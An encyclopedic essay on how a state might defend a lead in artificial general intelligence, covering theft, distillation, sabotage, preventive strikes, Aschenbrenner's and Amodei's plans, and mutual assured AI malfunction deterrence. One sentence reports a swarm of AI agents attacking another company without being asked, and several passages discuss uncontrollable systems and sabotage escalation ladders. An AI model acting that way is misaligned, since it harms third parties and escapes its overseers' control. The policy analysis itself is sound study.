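# Defending a lead in artificial general intelligence against rival states

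## What a leading state would have to defend

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks. If one state reached it first, rivals might try to steal, copy or sabotage the technology, or end that state's lead by force. Strategists disagree about how large such a lead would be, how long it would last and what the leading state should do with it. Most have the United States and China in mind, usually with the United States ahead, though some of the planning concerns a Chinese lead.

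Writers define AGI differently. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes defines it as systems that reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, adds that AGI must be able to improve itself and create new applications without human help. This addition changes what a leading state would own. A system at human level amounts to a very large workforce, while one that also does the research by which AI improves could make progress accelerate rapidly, a prospect that writers call an intelligence explosion. This may lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

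The highest hopes and the worst fears both concern a decisive strategic advantage: an advantage large enough for a state to get its way against all others and to keep that position. Mueller collects four capabilities that advocates of AGI have said it could bring:

- military and cyber power against which other states could not protect themselves
- defences that would hold even against a large nuclear strike
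- economic growth explosive enough to shift the balance of power
- control of information good enough to manipulate an adversary's political system

All four are conjecture. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, doubts that AGI would free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, and Stokes thinks that AGI would not by itself give a state geopolitical dominance.

### The parts of a lead

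A lead in AI has several parts, and a rival would go after each in a different way.

| Part of the lead | What it is | How a rival could attack or match it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a trained model consists of; whoever copies them can run the model | Theft by hackers or insiders; partial copying through the model's outputs; tampering with the model |
| Algorithmic secrets | Unpublished methods that let a developer train a better model with the same computing power | Spying; hiring people who know them; working them out independently |
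| Compute and its supply chain | The chips and computing time used to train and run AI, with the factories and power supply behind them | Smuggling or renting chips; building a domestic chip industry; cyber sabotage; missiles and bombs |
| Skilled people | The researchers and engineers who can build the next system | Recruitment, bribery, threats, assassination |
| Pace of further progress | The speed at which the leader improves on what it has | Following close behind on the leader's results; damage to any of the other parts |

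Stolen weights would give a rival a copy of the leader's current model, but the rival would still need methods, chips and people to build the next one. Distillation requires no break-in. A developer asks a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which transfers part of the ability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats distillation as one channel among several and favours the term "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind another. Trailing by a few months lets Chinese laboratories adopt efficiency gains that American ones have already proven, and train on the same specialised datasets at lower cost. Their researchers can also read blog posts about promising techniques, and ideas spread through conversations at parties in San Francisco. Governments can prosecute spies, but they can do very little to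 stop ideas from spreading socially.

Skilled people may leave a leading state without any hostile act. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, and a growing number of them stay there to work. Compute is harder to lose in this way, because a rival cannot copy a data centre over a network. The same source puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

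A rival state can sabotage an AI project, damaging it covertly or openly, by cyber or physical means, short of war. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, lists possible targets including laboratories, chip foundries, data centres, power lines, the models themselves, and the people who build or finance them. The means range from tampering that nobody notices to assassination and long-range missiles. Stokes ranks the options for a state that has fallen behind by their risk of escalation. Cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", he writes, as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Missiles and bombs come last on his list, as the most dangerous choice, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. TechRadar also notes that Iranian missiles have already hit Amazon Web Services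 data centres, but an attack meant to stop another state from reaching AGI remains hypothetical.

These threats can conflict for an attacker. A rival that makes progress by following the leader would lose its source of ideas if it wrecked the leader's laboratories. Mueller allows that China's leaders might have no interest in preventive action and might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use themselves. Espionage would then be their priority, and sabotage would interfere with it. A leader therefore has to guess which kind of rival it faces, because fences and missile batteries are no substitute for limits on outside access to a model, which guard against distillation but not missiles.

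The leader also cannot easily guard against everything. Mueller points out that the defender bears most of the burden before any attack, through spending and slower work under heavier security, and that an attacker can still pick whatever the defender left exposed. The slower work does more harm when being first is more valuable.

### Why a rival might act early

A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to strike. Bombing a data centre out of fear of what a rival could do in three years is preventive, while firing first on seeing the rival fuel its missiles is pre-emptive. A pre-emptive attacker needs signs that the rival is preparing to attack, but a preventive attacker can act on a forecast alone, when no attack is imminent.

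Public argument tends to blur the distinction between preemptive and preventive attacks. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, accused Stokes's report of suggesting a "preemptive strike", but bombing data centres to keep China from reaching AGI first would ordinarily be called preventive. Mueller uses "preventive" more broadly than most scholars do, to include cyberattacks and other hostile acts short of war. He notes that a state that already had AGI might also be tempted to strike, to preserve its advantage.

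Preventive attacks arise from what political scientists call the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself today not to exploit its strength tomorrow. Suppose that two brothers share a bedroom and quarrel over the bed by the window. The elder is stronger now, but the younger will be bigger by next summer. The younger sincerely offers to take turns for good. But the elder knows that once his brother is bigger, nothing will hold him to the offer if their parents stay out of the quarrel. So the elder is tempted to settle the matter by force this spring, even though taking turns would suit both of them better than a fight.

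No higher authority can enforce promises between states. A leader could sincerely promise to use AGI for medicine and industry and never to threaten a rival's survival, but the rival would still have to consider what a later government might do with the same systems. The promise would also be hard to verify because, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues, the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, and inspectors would need deep access to a state's economic and military secrets. These problems can arise even if neither state has bad intentions. In a formal model of the problem, the outcome depends on how far and how fast power is expected to shift.

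### Four phases that may run together

Stokes divides the approach to AGI into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing it, one is on the verge of achieving it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. He assumes AGI for the sake of the analysis and does not predict whether or when it will arrive, although Wilkins and TechRadar both wrote that he treats it as inevitable. He calls his method "informed speculation".

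The threats to a leading state change from phase to phase. While both states are still trying to build AGI, the main worry is that the rival will draw on the leader's technology, and Stokes advises Washington to make sure that American resources do not aid Chinese AI development. The cusp is the most natural time for a preventive attack, because the rival can still stop the leader from getting AGI. For this phase, Stokes recommends that American officials hold a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they might intervene to halt a Chinese AGI project. For the phase in which only China has AGI, he advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology. These last two proposals come from an American think tank and assume that China is ahead. If the United States were ahead, it would have to expect planners in Beijing to have the same ideas.

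The scheme assumes that someone can tell which phase the world is in. Stokes himself warns that the phases might blur together if AGI's arrival is neither discrete nor observable. Capability might increase gradually over years with no clear threshold, or a state might cross the threshold in secret. A rival could then miss the moment it had planned for, or attack a leader that was nowhere near AGI. Mueller reaches a similar view from the study of deterrence, where decision-makers' beliefs about the technology matter more than its actual state. Stokes's recommendations include a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the key performance thresholds of advanced systems.

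Events in the autumn of 2026 show how hard that tracking would be, even with products that anyone can buy. In September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Benchmark scores did not settle the question either. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out the goal, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

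On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof consists of more than 17 million lines of code for a program that checks mathematical reasoning. Inc. Russia reported that within a week it had passed a series of independent technical checks by a specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, though the institute that offers a prize for the proof had not yet accepted it. Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still could not drive themselves in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Shane Legg, a co-founder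 of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, which implies that he did not think it had already arrived. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) noted that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

LeCun and Musk disagree partly about what the term AGI means. LeCun counts physical skill and Musk apparently does not, so Musk is on firmer ground on that point if the definition is limited to cognitive tasks. But an excellent mathematical result is evidence of mathematical ability, and the usual definitions of AGI require breadth. If people with full access to a model cannot agree on whether it is AGI, a rival's intelligence service will do worse at judging an unreleased one.

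### Who holds the lead in late 2026

Companies, not governments, build the leading systems. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. American competitors include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. China has large technology groups such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. A "leading state" would therefore have to defend assets that belong mostly to private firms, which have customers to serve and staff who can resign. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might even doubt Washington's ability to control and use AGI that an American company had developed, which could make an American lead look less threatening to them.

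Recent estimates put the United States roughly six to nine months ahead of China. Reports disagree about whether that lead is shrinking. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that China was closing the gap, while Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* later described tighter chip controls and new obstacles to distillation that might widen it. There is also no agreed figure for a safe lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer to how far ahead would be far enough.

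There are four views on what a leading state should do. Some people think it should hold the lead and use it. Others expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance and would settle for mutual deterrence. Sceptics expect less from the lead than both its supporters and its opponents do. Advocates of restraint would have the state reassure its rivals and forgo dominance. These groups disagree about whether a state can keep the technology secret, how fast rivals would catch up, whether the leader can protect its computing sites, and when fear of falling behind would make a state strike first.

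## The case for holding the lead and using it

People who hold this view expect somebody to build superintelligence and whoever builds it first to set the terms for everyone else. They want a democracy to build it first, with a comfortable lead, because a government that fears losing by a month will cut corners on safety. The leading state would keep rivals from copying the technology or catching up. It would use the time to make its own systems safe and to settle the rules under which other countries get access to them.

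### From Bostrom to Aschenbrenner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate much of its vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence would obtain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one sufficient for complete world domination. His answer depended on the length of the takeoff, his term for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasted days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before a second one had started. If it lasted decades, several projects could go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought that a takeoff of months or a few years could go either way. A six-month lead would therefore matter far more in a takeoff of thirty days than in one of thirty years.

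Bostrom feared that competing projects would skimp on safety, and he did not recommend a national race. He wanted superintelligence developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Ten years later, in his essay series Situational Awareness (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used much the same analysis to propose a programme for one country, writing that "the United States must win".

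His argument begins with automated research. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a developer can run enormous numbers of them day and night, and Aschenbrenner expected them to make about a decade of algorithmic progress within a year. This would turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose a rival state is six months behind when the leader automates its research, and each month of automated research produces as much progress as ten months of human research. By the time the rival automates its own research six months later, the leader has made the equivalent of five years of progress, and the two states' systems differ as much as today's models differ from those of five years ago.

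Aschenbrenner writes that with superintelligent systems doing military research, armed forces could go through a century of technological change in less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show the effect of a 20 to 30 year gap in technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. He adds that it would probably let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be launched, which Fearon and other sceptics doubt.

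The rest of Aschenbrenner's argument concerns safety, which separates him from people who simply want to win. He expects developers to face systems they do not know how to trust or control. They might have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or divert a large share of their compute to safety research. A state with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it this way. A state only two months ahead would not have that margin, and he expects it would keep racing out of fear of its rival.

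### Aschenbrenner's programme

Aschenbrenner did not think the American lead was secure. In the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it might build the largest computing clusters faster. He also thought security at American laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could easily steal the key methods. They might even copy the weights of an automated researcher, which would let China start an intelligence explosion of its own. Writing in June 2024, he warned that the laboratories would leak key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months unless they locked down. He wanted companies to build their clusters in the United States, and said the laboratories had a duty to work with the intelligence services and the armed forces.

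Aschenbrenner doubted that any start-up could handle superintelligence and predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compared it to the Pentagon's relationship with contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and did not expect it to require outright nationalisation. Close allies would join the project, including Britain, which has Google DeepMind's researchers, and Japan and South Korea, which have important parts of the chip supply chain. A much larger group of countries would share the benefits without taking part in development.

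Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer its rivals a bargain, but only once it is clearly going to win. Washington would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept non-proliferation and safety rules. He takes the idea from nuclear history, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that joined the non-proliferation regime, and backed that regime with its military power.

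He wants the United States to secure its lead before negotiating because he thinks an earlier treaty would collapse. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. If a few months' head start in AGI were decisive, a secret crash programme would gain a great deal, and each side would expect the other to start one. His proposed bargain avoids this problem by relying on American superiority instead of mutual trust, so for the rivals it would be closer to terms of surrender than to arms control.

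### How Amodei's coalition strategy changed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), in which an "entente" of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". It would also offer the benefits of AI to a growing circle of supporters, until even its worst adversaries would do better to accept the bargain than to compete. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy fundamentally flawed, even for a reader who cares only about American national security.

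For the next year and a half, Anthropic's public case was largely about chips. In early 2025, after DeepSeek had released its strongest models, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic said democracies had a substantial lead in compute, but conceded that Chinese laboratories' models were not far behind in intelligence.

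Amodei's emphasis shifted gradually. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reported that in January 2026 he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies, but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By June he was asking for mandatory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

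The larger change came in September, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Now he thought that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, agreed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

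The prospect of a Chinese lead still alarmed Amodei. His rule is that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling.

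In 2026 Amodei still supported the coalition and chip controls from his 2024 plan. But instead of enlarging the lead as quickly as possible, he now wanted to use part of it to improve safety, as Aschenbrenner had suggested two years earlier. Under the 2024 plan, rivals would accept a bargain once they had fallen behind. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he now wanted to seek agreement during the race, in four stages that run from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

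The same article found a contradiction in asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead. The two requests are compatible if chip controls slow China more than pacing slows the United States, because the controls then give the United States time to be careful. But they give China no reason to slow down voluntarily. The New Indian Express cited a formal model of this situation from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader pauses while the state behind it races to catch up. In the model, the trailing state stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when it is short of chips.

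Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), allows a rough estimate of how much of a lead caution uses up. Published at the end of November, it set out principles for legislation and described steps that Anthropic had already taken, including delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that he called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead, although a delay at one company shortens the country's lead by less if its American competitors carry on.

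Amodei also wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Repeated for each generation, these waits could quickly use up a short lead, though the time lost would be less than the full wait because researchers could keep working with older models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei considers the American advantage large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that he supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. He still rejects a full pause. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," he wrote, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

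### Official policy and the idea of a national project

American policy openly aims for dominance in AI. In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order committing the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". That July, the White House called unchallenged technological dominance a national security imperative in its AI Action Plan. At a House hearing in June 2025, a speaker said that leadership in AI may well determine the future balance of power (U.S. Congress, 2025).

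By September 2026 Trump was using the same argument against slowing down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, as quoted in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would agree that the lead is valuable, but both value it partly because the leader can give up some of that time for safety, which Trump's argument doesn't allow for.

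Advisers have proposed a government-led project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president, gives the most detailed version of the proposal. It came from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy organisation that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded.

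The memo recommends running several "moonshot" programmes in parallel instead of a single project. One would put a large computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region, where permits come quickly and the government would have easy access to the results. A general would run it and report to the president's AI adviser, an arrangement borrowed from Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. For the first six months, a steering committee of scientists and technologists would set the direction, like the committee that started American work on radar and the atomic bomb in 1940.

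The Special Competitive Studies Project also wants the National Security Council to prepare defensive and offensive options. The defensive options include export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data, mandatory cybersecurity standards, and a role for the officials who now track chemical and biological weapons. The offensive options would let the president "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that a rival had turned into weapons against the United States. The memo describes the prize as dominance "for the next century".

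The memo and Aschenbrenner's essays make different assumptions about what AGI would cost to build. The Special Competitive Studies Project argues that AGI does not depend on hardware alone, so the country can afford several attempts at once. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to cost a trillion dollars and draw 100 gigawatts of power. If he is right, even the United States would struggle to build several, and a national project would have to pool the companies' chips.

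### Speed, secrecy and rivals who wait

Aschenbrenner's own figures show that his argument depends heavily on a fast takeoff. If armed forces went through a century of change in ten years, each year of lead would equal about ten years of military technology. A lead of two to three years would then match the technology gap in the Gulf War. But a lead of six to twelve months, the most that Amodei thinks American companies usually have over Chinese ones, would equal only five to ten years. For leads this short, Aschenbrenner relies on the bolder conjecture that the first superintelligent systems might win almost at once, for example by hacking and shutting down a rival's armed forces.

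The Gulf War may also make technology look more decisive on its own than it is. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in the 1990s that the coalition's weapons produced such a lopsided result only in combination with Iraqi mistakes. Bauschard makes a related point about AI-driven drones, which need minerals, factories, trained engineers and organised military units as well as a good model. Aschenbrenner replies that automated researchers would solve robotics, and that robots would then build the factories. He allows up to a decade for this to give the leader a crushing economic advantage, but rivals could respond in that time. He also insists that "no godlike advances are necessary". This is fair, since the Gulf War coalition had none, but it does not show that a lead of months in AI would produce a gap of decades in military technology.

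The argument also depends on the leader keeping its secrets, and Aschenbrenner is as pessimistic about that as his critics. Some of them say that stolen methods would be little use to China without practical know-how. He answers that Chinese teams already know how to train large models and that someone could explain the missing recipe in an hour's call. If so, a single leak could end the lead. The latest date he gave for locking down the laboratories passed in June 2026. Five months later, Amodei said one reason for Anthropic's delay was to better protect the next model's weights, so at least one leading company was still not satisfied with its security.

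Rivals can shorten the lead without stealing anything. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. On these figures, imitation has already cut the American lead by about half. Proponents conclude that the United States should guard its work more closely. They can add that secrecy only has to last until the leader has passed through the decisive months. A government could plausibly keep a small project secret for that long, but it would be much harder for companies that sell their best models to the public.

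Finally, the strategy works only if the rival waits while the leader pulls away. Aschenbrenner admits that states would have a strong incentive to disable each other's clusters before one side gained a permanent advantage. His main answer is the offer to share benefits. He argues that a rival that knew it had lost would prefer a good settlement to a desperate attack. But Washington would be making the offer when the commitment problem is most severe. China would have to accept a promise of non-interference from a state that, by his own account, could soon destroy China's nuclear forces. The offer would be more convincing if it gave China something it could keep whatever Washington later decided, but any such guarantee would reduce the dominance the strategy is meant to secure.

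A rival might also wait because it doubts that AGI would be decisive. Andrew Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that China appears to be pursuing a different goal from the United States. In his account, American companies want AGI that improves itself, while Chinese companies want to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for most purposes. This difference would give the United States more time, but Aschenbrenner doesn't expect it to last, because the events that would persuade Washington that AGI is near, such as the automation of software engineering, would be just as visible in Beijing. The strategy is therefore safest while rivals doubt that AGI would be decisive, and its supporters make that doubt harder to sustain by announcing that whoever wins AI wins everything.

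### What state control would add and cost

A government could give a private developer things that the developer cannot buy, such as secure sites, vetted staff and help from counterintelligence officers, and only a government can offer Beijing a deal. It could also make every company slow down together, whereas a company that pauses alone may lose its place to a competitor. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

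Commercial incentives are another reason for public control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for slowing down. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei is sincere, but even if he is, a company in that position has a stake in where the limits are set.

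Washington has already tried a cruder form of control. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security concerns without defining them. Earlier that month, reports had emerged that about half a dozen of the company's engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. The order shows how quickly and bluntly a government can restrict a private product. A ban on all foreigners shuts out British and Japanese users along with Chinese ones, which conflicts with a strategy that depends on allies. If such a ban covered employees, it would also remove many of the researchers on whom the lead depends.

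State control would concentrate power as well. Aschenbrenner fears a dictator with robotic police and near-perfect lie detectors. He trusts the American constitution to prevent anything similar at home, but others do not. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. A writer in Current Affairs called Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", given who commands the American armed forces. A single project under a president would also remove some of the checks competing companies place on one another. The Special Competitive Studies Project's parallel programmes would keep some of that competition, but all of them would answer to the White House.

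A national project would also change how rivals judge the lead. Mueller thought Chinese leaders might take comfort in doubts about Washington's control of the technology. They could no longer do so if the project had a cluster on a military base, a general in charge and a plan for attacking foreign AGI systems.

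## The case that rivals would sabotage any bid for dominance

A rival that learned of a project like this might try to wreck it before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposes a strategy based on that expectation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Two months earlier, the policy organisation that Schmidt founded had urged the president to pursue AGI for the sake of American dominance. But the paper predicted that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to dominate the others through AI. It called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear powers from attacking one another.

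The three authors wanted the United States to keep competing, but they opposed a rush to superintelligence under competitive pressure. According to Michael Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, their plan also includes controls on the spread of advanced chips and enough investment to keep others from getting ahead.

### Why rivals would fear both success and failure

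Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence. It might lose control of the system, which could then do as much harm to China as to the United States. Or it might keep control and become strong enough to disarm China. Both outcomes endanger China, so Chinese leaders have a reason to stop the project even if they don't know which to expect.

This concern goes beyond the commitment problem. A leader that had always kept its word might persuade rivals that it would never attack them, but it could not promise that its engineers would make no mistakes. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that even the leader's allies would have reason for alarm.

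They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with full autonomy. Like Aschenbrenner, they think this could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. The threat to a rival depends on the size of the gap. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Oscar Delaney notes that the United States would gain no supremacy by reaching superintelligence a week before China if Chinese systems stayed nearly as good throughout.

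Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that MAIM is already the default, whether or not any government adopts it as policy. Hendrycks and Khoja list the weak points that make sabotage possible today: data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily, lax security at most laboratories, and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Intelligence services and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they would not need a new doctrine. The American proposals for halting a Chinese AGI project suggest that some planners think this way.

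Still, a state that can sabotage a rival's project may choose not to. David Abecassis, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, asks why the world has not already seen threats or sabotage against AI projects, beyond export controls. He wrote for himself, not for the institute. Defenders of the sabotage claim could answer that no state has yet made a bid that would provoke an attack, or that successful covert sabotage stays out of the news. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the claim hard to test, because several quiet years would look the same whether states were deterring one another or had never thought of attacking.

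### The escalation ladder

The original paper arranges a rival's options as a ladder, from small and secret attacks to large and open ones. Espionage comes first, because a state has to know how far its rival has got. Next comes covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders degrade a training run so that the model comes out late or works badly. A state could then mount open cyberattacks, and after that destroy data centres or the power stations that supply them. If all this failed, it could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call attacks on AI projects "maiming attacks", and they thought physical strikes on data centres would probably be unnecessary.

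Delaney adds further steps to the escalation ladder. Chinese agents could hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's connection to the grid. They could assassinate leading researchers. The most extreme steps are nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would ruin electronics across much of the continent. He thinks such a pulse could set AI development back by years, but he considers each step much less likely than the one below it.

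Escalating slowly gives the leading state several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder methods are enough. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a small, early act of sabotage can make clear what the attacker will not accept when talks have failed to do so.

Covert sabotage, at the bottom of the escalation ladder, is a poor way to signal Beijing's limits. It works best when engineers mistake it for a software fault, but a leader who thinks a training run failed by accident learns nothing about those limits. To send a message, the saboteur has to reveal itself to the victim, which invites retaliation and shows the victim which weakness to repair.

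### How far the nuclear comparison holds

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make mutual assured destruction stable and check whether they hold for AI projects. They judge that four are missing: a clear red line, visibility, attribution, and a common understanding of the rules. They consider the other three uncertain. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis uses a checklist from the general study of deterrence and finds many of the same gaps. The table compares the two cases on the conditions that matter most.

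| What deterrence needs | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| A known red line | A missile launch is unmistakable | AI systems take over research by degrees |
| A visible project | Early-warning systems detect a launch in time to respond | Rivals must judge from outside what a model can do |
| An attack that works | Retaliation would almost certainly devastate the aggressor | Sabotage may only delay the project |
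| A credible threat | The victim retaliates after suffering an attack | The saboteur has to strike first and risk retaliation |
| Limits on escalation | Both sides stay safe as long as neither attacks | A state may have to attack in order to enforce the rule |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because nuclear deterrence works by retaliation and MAIM works by preemption. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, though attacks of this kind are usually called preventive rather than preemptive. A saboteur doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, because it acts before the leader has the weapon. The victim doesn't have to know who was responsible either, since a wrecked training run is a setback regardless. They also point out that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though its textbook conditions have never been fully met.

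They are right about retaliation, and this somewhat weakens the checklists. But the same difference removes the main reason to think the arrangement would be stable. Mazarr says that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow kept the peace because neither could gain by striking first, but under MAIM each state relies on being able to strike first. The deterrent fails if a state does nothing while its rival races ahead, whereas a nuclear power can honour its side of the bargain by doing nothing.

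### Red lines that nobody can see

Hendrycks and Khoja offer one red line. They say sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival state had a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation of AI without human help. They agree with their critics that "AGI" would be useless as a threshold, and the disputes over GPT-6 Astra support that view.

Automated research also has no clear threshold. If AI systems do a quarter of a laboratory's research this year and half of it next year, a rival has no obvious day on which to act. Wildeford and Delaney call this salami slicing, as does Abecassis, because each step is too small to provoke a fight. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis adds that AI abilities tend to improve together, so a company that only wants a better programming tool will also end up with a better AI researcher. A foreign intelligence service has to estimate these abilities from outside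 the company, when even the developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do and often add abilities after the main training has finished.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive an attack would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Similarly, Delaney argues that Russia cannot be sure what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but that the doubt still restrains it.

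In these examples, everyone can see that something has happened, such as a grid failing or a jet crossing a border, and the only doubt is about the response. With automated research, a government may also be unsure whether its rival has done anything, because the work happens inside a company's computers and may look much the same from outside as it did a month earlier.

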